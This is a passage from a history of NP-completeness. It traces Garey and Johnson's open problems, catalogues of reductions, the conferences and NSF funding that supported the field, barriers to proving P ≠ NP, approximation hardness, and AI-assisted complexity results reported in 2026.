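Researchers settled six of the twelve open problems within about two years of publication, proving three to be in P and three NP-complete. Settling four more took until 2006. Buriol, Figueiredo and colleagues (2020), in *The Guide to NP-Completeness Is 40 Years Old*, still counted ten solved, five in P and five NP-complete. The last two still appear to be open in December 2026.

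Garey and Johnson had chosen these problems because they resisted classification, which made them good candidates for the intermediate problems that Ladner's theorem guarantees if P ≠ NP. None of the ten turned out to be intermediate. *And Then There Were Two* speculates that natural problems may come only in distinct levels of difficulty, with nothing between easy and NP-complete. The ten results are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because researchers know how to show that a problem is in P or NP-complete, while a proof that one is intermediate would also prove that P ≠ NP. An intermediate problem would therefore stay on the list. The post adds three candidates that Garey and Johnson did not list separately, including circuit minimization, which Yablonsky studied in the 1950s, and guesses that circuit minimization might be the last problem left on the list.

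### Johnson's column

New results soon made the catalogue out of date, so in 1981 Johnson started "The NP-Completeness Column: An Ongoing Guide" in the *Journal of Algorithms*. The first column reported on the twelve open problems.

In his sixteenth column, in 1985, Johnson examined what happens to famous hard problems when the network has some special form. He drew up a table with 30 types of network and 11 questions about each, 330 entries in all. He marked 71 entries as open, with a code for how hard each looked to resolve. He judged 19 of the 30 entries on colouring the lines of a network to be "apparently open but possibly easy to resolve". Buriol and colleagues found that 14 of those 19 were still open 35 years later.

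*Revising Johnson's table for the 21st century* corrects an entry on Hamiltonian circuits in the table. It also supplies new references for results that had rested on private communications, or on sources that were hard to obtain or did not confirm the claim.

The column stopped in 1992. Johnson revived it in 2005 in another journal, *ACM Transactions on Algorithms*, where it appeared only occasionally. He meant it partly as preparation for a second edition of the book, which in 2012 he described as "perpetually planned but never started". Later printings of the first edition added only a two-page update on errors and open problems.

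### Catalogues since 1979

Others extended the catalogue in separate directions. Grüne and Pfaue (2025) list several successors in *A Compendium of Reductions*, including a 1990s website on how well algorithms can approximate NP-hard problems and a 1995 book on P-complete problems. Their own website, reductions.network, displays problems as points and reductions as lines between them. Users can select only the reductions that preserve the number of solutions, which are the ones needed for counting problems. Anyone can submit an entry, and a program checks its format but not its mathematics.

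The book's missing proofs are still a nuisance, especially for teachers. An instructor at Ohio Wesleyan University started *Annotated NP-Complete Problems* because most of the book's entries give only the problem the reduction starts from and a reference, and sometimes omit even the reference. That made it hard to tell whether a problem would suit a homework assignment. The project sketches the reductions and rates their difficulty for students from 1 to 10.

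The original papers do not always help. *The Karp Dataset* (2025), a collection of dozens of reductions in a standard format, notes that published proofs often compress the tedious steps and that some contain inaccuracies. Its own proofs omit the argument that the reduction runs in polynomial time.

A reduction written as a program can be tested. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (Pan, An and Liu, 2026) describes a library of 190 problem types and 265 reductions, built in about three months with AI agents writing most of the code. The largest earlier library of this kind had fewer than 20 types. To test a reduction, the software translates a small input, solves the new problem, translates the solution back and compares it with a direct solution of the original. This catches many errors but cannot show that the reduction is right for every input. The library is also useful in practice because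 chains of reductions lead from 129 of the problem types to integer programming, for which good commercial software exists. Chains from 3SAT, which show that a problem is hard, reach only 78 types.

Senellart and Gnatenko's catalogue of September 2026 offers a stronger guarantee, because the proof assistant Lean has checked every reduction and every claim of NP-completeness in it. An older collection, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, also contains checked reductions. But it assumes that the problem at the root of its tree of reductions is NP-hard, so it does not prove that any of the others are.

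## Conferences, departments and research funding

When researchers began to fill Garey and Johnson's catalogue, they could already present results at two annual conferences and look for jobs in new computer science departments. In the United States they could also apply for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Nearly all of these institutions were older than Cook's theorem. Perhaps they would have made the field grow whatever its members worked on, or perhaps they could support growth but the field lacked a productive method until 1971.

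### From circuits to algorithms

The conference now called Foundations of Computer Science, or FOCS, began in Chicago in October 1960 as a symposium on switching circuits and logical design. It became "Switching and Automata Theory" in 1966. The organizers chose the present name in 1975 because the conference's scope had become much broader, according to IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS)*.

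*Happy Fiftieth Birthday FOCS* (Lipton, 2009) lists papers from several early FOCS meetings. Most of the 13 papers from 1963 were about circuits, and only one title, Patrick Fischer's, mentioned Turing machines. Many of the 28 papers from 1966 were still about circuits, but several dealt with formal languages, and Cobham spoke about recognizing perfect squares. In 1971 John Hopcroft and Karp presented a fast algorithm for forming as many pairs as possible between two groups, and Robert Tarjan presented depth-first search, a way of exploring a network that many later algorithms use. Neither paper was about NP-completeness. The meeting took place in the autumn, after Cook's talk but before Karp's, so some theorists had turned to efficient algorithms for network problems before they knew that so many of these problems were NP-complete.

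Miller (2009), in *A Brief History of the IEEE/CS Technical Committee on Mathematical Foundations*, gives an economic reason for the shift. In the early 1960s circuits were expensive, so engineers wanted the smallest one for each task. Karp's first project at IBM was about minimizing circuits. As circuits became cheaper and computations larger, time and memory became the main constraints, and more theorists began to study them.

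Getting a paper into the symposium also became harder. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) formed a special interest group for theorists, now called SIGACT, in 1968, and the group held the first STOC in May 1969. Miller writes that this second conference relieved some of the pressure, although it drew on the same researchers and many of the same committee members. In 1984 Johnson listed regular attendance at STOC and FOCS among the defining characteristics of a theoretical computer scientist, according to Wikipedia's *Symposium on Theory of Computing*.

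The numbers were small. These are the available figures for STOC's first years, with 1972 and 1973 missing:

| Year | Papers submitted | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 70 | 27 |
| 1971 | 50 | 23 |
| 1974 | 95 | 35 |
| 1975 | 87 | 31 |
| 1976 | 83 | 30 |
| 1977 | 87 | 31 |
| 1978 | 120 | 38 |
| 1979 | 111 | 37 |
| 1980 | 125 | 47 |

In the year of Cook's paper, the committee accepted almost half of the submissions. About half of the accepted papers dealt with grammars, formal languages, parsing or automata, much as in 1969. Submissions had risen by 1974 but then hardly changed until 1977, while NP-completeness was spreading through scheduling and other parts of optimization.

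### A symposium without a name for its subject

The symposium at which Karp presented his 21 problems had 225 registrants, about as many as STOC and FOCS attracted three decades later, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Complexity of Computer Computations* (2005). IBM and the US Navy's Office of Naval Research sponsored it. The post describes the symposium as marking a turn in theoretical computer science from logic, automata and grammars towards algorithms and complexity.

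According to the preface to the proceedings, the area these researchers had moved into had no generally accepted name. The preface describes it by examples: finding the smallest number of steps needed for tasks such as sorting or multiplying matrices, designing better algorithms, studying the effects of doing several steps at once, and comparing whole classes of problems, such as those that can be solved in polynomial time. Karp's paper belonged to the last of these.

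In the panel discussion, the moderator, Raymond Miller, asked how the theory was developing from scattered results into something more unified. Robert Floyd answered, "Slowly." Hopcroft proposed changing that to "it's not", since the problems Karp had shown to be complete might still turn out to have linear-time algorithms. Charles Fiduccia thought that researchers paid too little attention to specifying a model of computation. Albert Meyer disagreed, saying that they had plenty of models but could not prove lower bounds for any of them.

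Karp wanted a better name for the field. He thought "computational complexity" was too broad, because Blum and others were using it for their abstract theory, and that "concrete computational complexity" sounded like civil engineering. He also expected the new material to enter undergraduate courses quickly. Two years later Rice (1974), in *B74-1 Complexity of Computer Computations*, a review of the proceedings, noted that the panel had not settled on a name or agreed well on the field's content.

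In March 1972 the field had sponsors, a large audience and four future Turing Award winners on one panel, but its researchers did not agree on what it was about. Karp's reductions were one item on the programme, and not everyone yet saw them as the work that would unify the subject.

### Departments and laboratories

Hartmanis and Stearns did their work on time limits at General Electric. Hartmanis then left to found Cornell's computer science department in the mid-1960s and continued his complexity work there with NSF support, as the National Research Council recounts. Richards Adrion, who ran the NSF's theory programme from 1976 to 1978, recalled in *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion* (Aspray 1990) that Patrick Fischer came to Cornell at about the same time as Hartmanis, and that the department later recruited Hopcroft. Fischer, who had spoken about Turing machines at the 1963 circuit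 symposium, also chaired the first STOC.

Adrion named Cornell, Berkeley, MIT and the University of Illinois as the main centres of theory. Their doctoral students took jobs in newer departments and brought their advisers' interests with them, forming recognizable "camps" of Hartmanis's and Meyer's students around the country. New ideas could spread through these students. The algorithms seminar that Karp thanked and the course in which Meyer taught Cook's theorem both took place at these centres.

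Separate computer science departments also hired theorists whom mathematics departments did not want. Berkeley's mathematics department denied Cook tenure before he had proved his theorem, and Toronto's computer science department hired him.

Some mathematicians remained doubtful about theoretical computer science for decades. In Aspray's *An Interview with Alvin Thaler* (1990), Thaler, a mathematician who had worked at the NSF since 1971 and helped to distribute research money, said he was not sure the field was "an intellectual discipline in its own right". He admitted that he was generalising broadly, and his remark is not evidence of why Berkeley turned Cook down twenty years earlier.

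Industrial laboratories employed theorists too. Cobham worked at IBM, as had Karp before moving to Berkeley, and Bell Labs hired Johnson, whose doctorate was in mathematics. The National Research Council explains that some large companies let researchers pursue long-term theory alongside work of more direct use. Managers also supported the writing of books that drew a subject together, as *Computers and Intractability* does, because they brought prestige and helped with recruitment.

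The supply of new researchers grew from a low base. American universities awarded 128 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 1970–71, according to Route Fifty's *By the numbers* (2003). The same government series gives 240 for 1980, and the other counts for that year in the National Academies' *Computing the Future* are slightly lower, down to 218. *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science* covers 60 departments that were producing doctorates in 1975–76. These figures are for all of computer science, not just theory.

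### What the NSF paid for

The NSF began to support theoretical work on computing soon after its foundation in 1950, at first through its mathematics division. It set up an Office of Computing Activities in 1967, according to its own account for 1970, *Computing Activities in Education and Research*. The National Research Council dates the office to 1970, but the NSF's *18th Annual Report*, which covers fiscal year 1968, already treats computing as a separate part of the organization.

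The starting date of the theory programme is less certain. The National Research Council links it to the office and so to 1970, while Adrion thought it began in the late 1960s but could not really remember. Either way, it began before Cook's talk, possibly very shortly before.

Thomas Keenan, who worked at the NSF, recalled the reasoning behind the programme. Computer science had acquired its title "without much science in it", and the staff decided that a science needed theory. They encouraged applicants in every part of computing to give their proposals some theoretical basis. The policy would have favoured automata or the semantics of programming languages as much as complexity.

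Theory was also cheap to fund. Adrion described the usual grant as paying for summer salary, at most one student, and travel to FOCS. He considered the NSF almost the only source of money for this kind of work, since the Defense Department's research agency preferred to build systems. Karp's 1972 paper acknowledges an NSF grant. Cook's theorem came from Canada, where researchers had other sources of support.

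By 1980 the NSF had funded nearly 400 projects in computational theory, according to the National Research Council. That number probably overstates the support for complexity theory, because when Adrion arrived in 1976 the theory programme also covered programming-language semantics, automated theorem proving, numerical computing and a good deal of machine learning.

The same breadth makes the best-known figures on funding harder to interpret. Theory's share of the NSF's budget for computing research fell from 20% in 1973 to 7% in 1996, because the total budget grew roughly tenfold in cash terms. Spending on theory rose from less than $2 million to almost $7 million, although after inflation the increase was only 13%, or about half a per cent a year. The NSF also moved several subjects out of the theory programme after 1976, which may account for part of the fall in share.

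The NSF did not choose NP-completeness as a priority. Adrion remembered that until he left, people who did good work could get funding, and programme managers were not deliberately deciding what theorists studied. His successor favoured applications such as cryptography and parallel computers, and cut back somewhat on the core subjects of STOC and FOCS. By then Garey and Johnson had almost finished their catalogue.

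Shortly before leaving in 1978, Adrion helped fund Theorynet, which gave theorists email through a commercial network and reached as far as Australia. A later study traced a lot of joint research to it. Theorynet came too late to explain the rapid spread of the early reductions, which researchers shared by post, in lectures and over lunch.

### Institutions and method compared

Institutions most convincingly explain how quickly research on NP-completeness developed. Karp presented his 21 problems only ten months after Cook's talk. Conferences brought Cook's result to researchers who could use it, and departments employed enough of these researchers that some did. In the Soviet Union, where many optimization specialists distrusted the theory of algorithms, Levin's equivalent theorem had no comparable following.

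Meetings, jobs and grants alone do not explain why complexity theory overtook automata theory. The same conferences had served circuit design and automata theory for a decade, and most of the papers at STOC in 1971, where Cook spoke, were on automata theory. The other 22 papers had the same audience as Cook's and appeared in the same proceedings.

Researchers in numerical computing took part in the 1972 symposium alongside those who worked on combinatorial problems, and the NSF funded both groups through one programme. Yet Computational Complexity observes that, with small exceptions, the two never integrated well. Adrion's successor moved numerical computing out of the theory programme. Sharing funding and a meeting did not give the two groups a common subject, whereas reductions gave one to people working on logic, networks and scheduling, many of whom had started out in separate fields.

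The growth figures also support the method, though less clearly. The number of known NP-complete problems rose from three in 1971 to more than 300 by the middle of 1978. Annual doctorates in computer science did not quite double between 1971 and 1980, and submissions to STOC were no higher in 1977 than in 1975. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a running total and the others are annual. One paper could also contain several reductions, and researchers in operations research often published elsewhere. Still, there were far too few new theorists to account for the number of results. Much of the work must have come from people who already had jobs and changed their research topics, as Karp, Lawler and Hopcroft did.

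That is a narrower claim than saying that NP-completeness made the field large. Submissions to STOC did not climb in the mid-1970s, as they should have if the method had drawn many people into theory. The big expansion came later and included all of computer science, where annual doctorates rose from 240 in 1980 to 538 in 1989, according to the government series. Theory was a small part of computer science, so NP-completeness can hardly have been the main cause.

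## Reductions since 1980, up to the AI-assisted results of 2026

By 1980, reductions linked several hundred problems to SAT, but nobody had proved that any of them is hard. A reduction only compares the difficulty of two problems. A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every polynomial-time algorithm for SAT, including those that nobody has thought of. Results from 1975 and 1994 suggest that the most natural strategies for doing this will fail.

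### Why the obvious proofs fail

Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) used oracles to show a limit of diagonalization. The proof of the time hierarchy theorem runs a program and reverses its answer, which works just as well if every program can consult the same oracle. A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would therefore hold for every oracle, yet some oracles make P and NP equal. One such oracle decides whether formulas with "for every" and "there exists" are true, a problem that is complete for PSPACE. With its help, a machine can quickly solve any problem that needs only polynomial memory, including trying every possible proof in turn. Other oracles, like the lock with a secret code, make the classes different, so a proof that P = NP can't hold for every oracle either. A successful proof must use some fact about computation that stops being true when programs can consult an oracle. Cook's grid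 uses the fact that each cell depends only on three neighbouring cells, which fails with an oracle because the oracle's answer depends on the whole question.

In the 1980s, theorists tried to show that some problem in NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size, which would imply P ≠ NP, but they succeeded only for restricted kinds of circuit. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed that these proofs share a pattern, which they called a *natural proof*. Each proof finds a property that most functions have but no function with small circuits has. A program can quickly test for this property in a function's complete table. Such a test would also break ciphers, because a good cipher uses small circuits to produce tables that look random, and the test would tell them apart from truly random ones. If strong enough ciphers exist, as most cryptographers believe, no natural proof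 can show that a problem in NP needs large circuits. If Nash's conjecture that most complicated ciphers are exponentially hard to break is true, it would help explain why he was right not to expect a proof.

### The permanent and the determinant

Valiant proposed an easier target in 1979. He had proved that counting the complete pairings of n men and n women is #P-complete, and this count is the value of a polynomial called the *permanent*. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant from linear algebra is ad − bc. In larger tables, too, the two differ only in some of their signs. The determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot. Theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the polynomials that are easy in this sense and the permanent is complete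 for VNP.

On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least about 2 to the power (log n)^(4/3) operations, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ. Leaving constants aside, Anthropic's bound is n raised to a slowly growing power, which reaches 10 only when n has about 300 digits, but the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Its proof splits into two cases, one of which uses diagonalization.

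Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) why this doesn't settle P versus NP. Circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and they are easier to analyse. One can test whether such a circuit always computes zero by trying a few random numbers, but testing whether a logical formula is always false means solving SAT. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine", and in a December post he repeated an old prediction that he would not live to see a proof.

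Aaronson drew the opposite conclusion from the same autumn's results. In a post of 25 November he wrote of feeling "in my bones", for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow is more specific, because he names the missing technique. But he assumes it would take a long time to find, although several problems that theorists considered out of reach had just been solved within two months. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026.

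### Proofs that a checker can sample

While P versus NP stayed open, reductions came to show much more about how hard problems are to approximate. Sahni and Gonzalez had shown that rough answers to the travelling salesman problem can be as hard to find as exact ones, but their proof relied on making some distances huge, and most problems have no numbers that can be enlarged this way.

Cook's reduction doesn't help here. When the right answer is no, a fake accepting run made by changing one cell of the grid may break only one of the roughly 50,000 clauses in the toy formula. A program that satisfies nearly all the clauses therefore doesn't show whether the answer is yes or no.

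The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof") removed this obstacle. In two 1992 papers, Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved that, for every problem in NP, proofs can be written so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof. The checker always accepts a correct proof. If the right answer is no, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. The new form spreads information out as an error-correcting code does, so a mistake anywhere in the original proof shows up in many places.

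A short calculation turns this into a statement about 3SAT. Suppose the checker reads ten binary symbols.

1. The checker tosses so few coins that they can fall in only polynomially many ways. For each way, write clauses requiring that the ten symbols it reads would convince it.
2. Ten symbols have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values, so 1,024 clauses of ten terms are enough. Splitting each into eight clauses of three terms gives at most 8,192.
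3. If the answer is yes, a correct proof satisfies every clause.
4. If the answer is no, any supposed proof fails for at least half of the coin results and breaks at least one clause each time. At least one clause in 16,384 is then false, whatever the assignment.

An algorithm that could always tell these two cases apart would solve every problem in NP. In 1997 Johan Håstad widened the gap from a tiny fraction to almost one clause in eight. Nobody can widen it further, because setting each variable to true or false at random satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average.

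Karp's reductions from 1972 could then pass the gap on to other problems. For example, a formula might have 800 clauses, of which either all or only about 700 can be true together. Karp's network for this formula has 2,400 points, and its largest clique has 800 points in the first case and about 700 in the second. The smallest vertex cover in the complementary network therefore has 1,600 or about 1,700 points. An algorithm guaranteed to come within 6% of the smallest cover would distinguish the two cases, so no such polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

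A simple method repeatedly picks an uncovered edge and adds both its endpoints to the vertex cover, until every edge is covered. Any cover must include at least one endpoint of each chosen edge, so the result is at most twice the minimum size. Researchers had proved that finding a cover within 6% of the minimum is NP-hard, which left a wide gap between 6% and the 100% this method guarantees.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

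In 2002 Subhash Khot, then a doctoral student, proposed a hypothesis that would close many gaps like this one. Suppose a host has k tables and a rule for certain pairs of guests. Once either guest in a pair is seated, the rule allows exactly one table for the other. The simplest example is keeping enemies apart at two tables. Much the same method that works there quickly finds a seating that obeys every rule, if one exists.

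Khot conjectured, in what is now called the *Unique Games Conjecture*, that the problem becomes hard once a few rules have to be broken. With enough tables, it would be NP-hard to distinguish parties where 99% of the rules can hold from parties where not even 1% can, and the same would be true for percentages closer to 100 and 0.

If the unique games conjecture holds and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for vertex cover can guarantee a ratio better than 2 by any fixed amount. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm for max cut, another of Karp's problems, that always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible value. Under the same assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that, if the conjecture holds, one general method achieves the best possible guarantee for a whole family of problems like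 max cut.

These results depended on both the conjecture and P ≠ NP until 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof of the conjecture. They now depend only on P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. One of its first readers was his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years. She complained that the proof cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

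Three researchers had hurried to publish before OpenAI did, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported. A Chinese account, Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), reports that Dor Minzer of MIT heard rumours of the AI proof on 11 September and posted a 95-page manuscript with two doctoral students three days later. Their theorem is weaker than the Unique Games result, but it implies for the seating problem that even if a party fits at three tables, it is NP-hard to find a way to seat it at a hundred, or at any other fixed number.

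### SAT solvers and the worst case

Meanwhile, engineers were solving SAT instances every day. The formulas with more than a million variables that Vardi mentioned in 2010 typically come from checking chip and software designs. To find out whether any input makes a circuit malfunction, an engineer translates the question into a formula and runs a program called a *SAT solver* on it.

Most modern solvers use a method that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it and adds a clause ruling out that combination. For example, if x and y cannot both be true, it adds "not x or not y". In an industrial formula, one such clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments, perhaps because a chip consists of modules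 with few connections between them. No known theory fully explains why solvers do so well.

Some small formulas are still too hard for these solvers. Suppose 21 guests have all quarrelled with one another, so no two will share a table, and the host has 20 tables. A person can easily see that there is no solution. The problem can be written as a formula with only 420 variables. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that, for formulas of this kind, the type of reasoning these solvers use needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of guests. These formulas were also the kind of hard series that Cook had looked for without success in 1971.

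If P ≠ NP, any program for an NP-complete problem will be slow or wrong on some inputs. A proof of NP-completeness does not show which inputs those are, how large they have to be or whether they occur in practice, so it is not enough reason to abandon a project. Reductions can even help with such projects, since an engineer can translate the problem into SAT, which is often easy, and use a good solver. The same translation can be used to prove that SAT is hard.

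### Faster algorithms for problems thought to be hard

*Fine-grained complexity* uses reductions to study problems that are already in P. It asks, for example, whether an n² algorithm could be improved to n¹·⁹. Researchers based much of the subject on two problems:

- *3SUM* asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n² steps.
- *All-pairs shortest paths* asks for the distance between every two of n towns on a road map. The standard algorithms take about n³.

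After decades without lowering the running-time exponents for certain problems, researchers hypothesized that they cannot be lowered. They then used reductions that preserve exponents to show that, if these hypotheses are true, the exponents for dozens of other problems cannot be lowered either.

The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypotheses are both false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms that take about n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps for 3SUM and n²·⁹⁹⁹⁵ for APSP. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it. For a million numbers, n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is only about 1% less than n², and the hidden constants are enormous, so the algorithms are probably impractical for now.

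The central algorithm solves a different problem. There are two large groups of n people each and a much smaller group of go-betweens. Given a set of selected pairs, with one person from each large group, the algorithm decides whether the two people in each pair share a go-between. Checking the pairs separately repeats a lot of work. Matrix multiplication answers the question for all n² pairs at once, including the unselected ones. Claude's algorithm modifies a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, skipping the steps needed only for unselected pairs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other methods and failed.

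Researchers had already devised reductions from 3SUM and shortest paths to the go-between problem to show that it is hard, and many considered it one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Vassilevska Williams's 2024 MIT lecture notes, *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle*, teach closely related reductions for the same purpose. In 2026, an algorithm used the reductions to the go-between problem as steps.

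What happened to any other problem depended on the direction of its reductions.

| Problem | Known link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the second-shortest route between two towns | Equivalent to shortest paths | Faster algorithm |
| Measure how much two labelled trees differ, for example to compare RNA molecules | Equivalent to shortest paths | Faster algorithm |
| Find three evenly spaced numbers in a list | Equivalent to 3SUM | Faster algorithm |
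| Decide whether three of n points lie on a line | 3SUM reduces to it | No faster algorithm, but the evidence of hardness is gone |

A problem equivalent to shortest paths also reduces *to* shortest paths, so the new algorithm solves it faster too. In 2020 researchers had a reduction from shortest paths to tree comparison, which was enough to show hardness. The reduction from tree comparison to shortest paths came only in 2025. Without it, the new algorithm would have removed the evidence that tree comparison is hard without providing a faster way to solve it.

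Alman and Vassilevska Williams noted that their methods did not affect hypotheses about SAT. The *exponential time hypothesis* states that 3SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. A stronger version implies that exhaustive search is nearly the best method for SAT with long clauses. OpenAI's 3SAT algorithm refuted both later that month. As Computational Complexity explains, this removed the support for many other results, such as the claim that no algorithm can find a clique of k points much faster than by trying every group of k points. Those claims may still be true, but they need new evidence.

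The new 3SAT algorithm does not speed up every NP-complete problem, because a reduction to 3SAT can make the input much longer. For example, a reduction might turn a travelling salesman problem with 50 cities into a formula with 2,500 variables. Solving that formula in slightly fewer than 2²⁵⁰⁰ steps is no improvement on solving the original problem in about 2⁵⁰. Such a reduction preserves polynomial-time solvability but not more precise bounds on running time.

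Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome "a great success for fine-grained complexity", because the reductions remain valid and let one discovery speed up many problems. As leading researchers in the field, they have an interest in saying so, but the long list of faster algorithms supports them. The refutations still weaken the original argument from hardness. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow defended relying on unproved hypotheses, partly because he thought they were unlikely to be disproved soon. Ten years later, one of his examples has been disproved and another, the Unique Games Conjecture, has been proved.

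P ≠ NP has stronger support than the three refuted hypotheses. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch points out that none of the three ever had anything like the Cook–Levin theorem behind it. A faster algorithm for 3SUM helps with a limited group of related problems, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP. But the argument that many clever people have tried and failed to find faster algorithms applies to P ≠ NP as well, and it now carries less weight. Gasarch suggests weaker replacements for the refuted hypotheses, such as that 3SUM has no algorithm with an exponent below 1.5, though he jokes that AI will refute those too.

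### When reductions become cheap

AI systems have also begun to construct parts of reductions, which Karp's successors did by hand. In 2025 Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta searched for gadgets using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs. Their problem was to divide a network's points into four groups so that the links between groups have the largest possible total weight. Using a gadget AlphaEvolve found, they proved that guaranteeing more than 98.7% of the maximum is NP-hard. The previous limit was 98.83%. Checking a candidate gadget could take exponential time, so they also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program.

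A year later, AI was producing whole theorems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) sorts 73 of OpenAI's October papers into 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One group, "Polynomial-time scheduling on three identical machines", appears to settle the three-processor problem on Garey and Johnson's list. That would leave graph isomorphism as the only one of the list's twelve problems still open. Lean has checked only some of the papers. Huxiu reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and corrected 14 more.

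The STOC 2027 programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, the conference's experimental rules limit each author to five papers, make submissions public with the authors' names, and require an author of each paper to explain it in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November 2026.

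This matters because, in Kuhn's account, students acquire judgement by solving problems that resemble ones they already know. If a machine finds the gadget, the theorem is just as true, but nobody has practised finding it. Routine NP-completeness proofs had already lost much of their research value by the 1980s, when they became homework. Harder and more original reductions may now lose theirs too.

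Efforts to understand known results still produce new ones. In *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) sought a more accessible explanation of the 3SUM breakthrough. They replaced matrix multiplication with a simpler technique for combining sets, and their algorithm takes about five pages. As an "unintended byproduct", their work also refuted a hypothesis that Alman and Vassilevska Williams had left open, by showing how to decide whether five numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero in fewer than about n³ steps. Two researchers working with swarms of AI agents produced another simplification of the same breakthrough, cutting 18 pages to seven, so people may not remain the only ones who do this kind of work.

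Cheap AI research also changes how useful a hardness proof is to someone with a practical problem. In Garey and Johnson's cartoon, an employee who can't find an efficient algorithm excuses himself by saying that many famous people can't either. That excuse stopped working in October 2026 for problems as hard as 3SUM, but it still works for NP-complete problems. It will become more convincing if AI systems make a serious attempt at a polynomial-time algorithm for them and fail too.

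## Why reductions were easy to reuse

Papadimitriou reported that about 6,000 papers a year mentioned NP-completeness in the mid-1990s, more than mentioned "compiler", "database" or "neural network". The papers came from fields as far apart as statistics and nuclear engineering. He asked what had made the idea "so pervasive and contagious".

Papadimitriou credited the subject matter and the method. Polynomial time is an appealing stand-in for what computers can do in practice, and most of what scientists and mathematicians hoped to compute lies in NP. The method settled most of the problems that researchers tried it on, and they could adapt it to new questions, such as whether approximate answers are easier to find than exact ones. He thought that ideas in general succeed if they are "invitingly elegant and methodical", allow variants and address a dissatisfaction that many researchers already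 feel.

Papadimitriou was explaining a success after the fact, when almost any feature of NP-completeness could pass for a cause. Theories that had some of the same features but did not spread offer a better test. His account and the history of the subject suggest seven features:

- A stranger can check a reduction.
- Reductions chain together.
- Every problem that someone proves hard becomes a new starting point.
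- Other fields had a stock of unsolved problems.
- Most natural problems turn out to be either easy or NP-complete, so effort usually yields an answer.
- The answer is useful to people outside complexity theory.
- Nobody has to settle P versus NP first.

### Each result made the next one easier

Because several polynomial-time translations in a row still take polynomial time, a new NP-complete problem is as valid a starting point for a reduction as SAT. It is often a better one, since authors can pick whichever known problem most resembles their own. For example, 3-partition, the problem of deciding whether numbers can be split into groups of three with equal sums, resembles filling equal gaps in a timetable. Lageweg and colleagues listed the twelve hardness results behind their table of single-machine scheduling problems, with a convenient starting problem for each. For seven of them it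 was 3-partition, which was not on Karp's list and was proved NP-complete by Garey and Johnson only in 1975.

The scheduling group even applied the method to their own project. They wanted to know the smallest number of open problems they would have to settle in order to settle all the rest, and they proved that finding this number is NP-hard by a reduction from vertex cover.

In the 1970s Leonard Berman and Juris Hartmanis found that the known NP-complete problems are more alike than the definition requires. As Fortnow and Homer recount, a polynomial-time translation matches the inputs of any two of these problems one to one, and another reverses it, also in polynomial time.

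Research on approximation is a cleaner test of how much starting points matter, because the output changed while the problems and conferences stayed much the same. Johnson describes approximation as "only a minor thread" of algorithms research until 1991. The PCP theorem then supplied a version of 3SAT with a built-in gap between good and bad solutions, and Johnson calls what followed an explosion of results. The theorem gave researchers a starting point, though it must also have attracted people because it was exciting in its own right.

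### Problems that other people wanted to solve

Karp "liked to fiddle around with concrete examples," according to the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives* (2013). He recalls that Cook's paper brought together complexity theory and combinatorial optimization. Complexity theory now had a way to compare the unsolved problems in optimization.

Blum's abstract theory had no such supply. It was at its height in 1971, when Hartmanis and Hopcroft's *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* described a theory that had become comprehensive within a decade. The paper concentrated on measures defined for all computable functions, as Blum's are.

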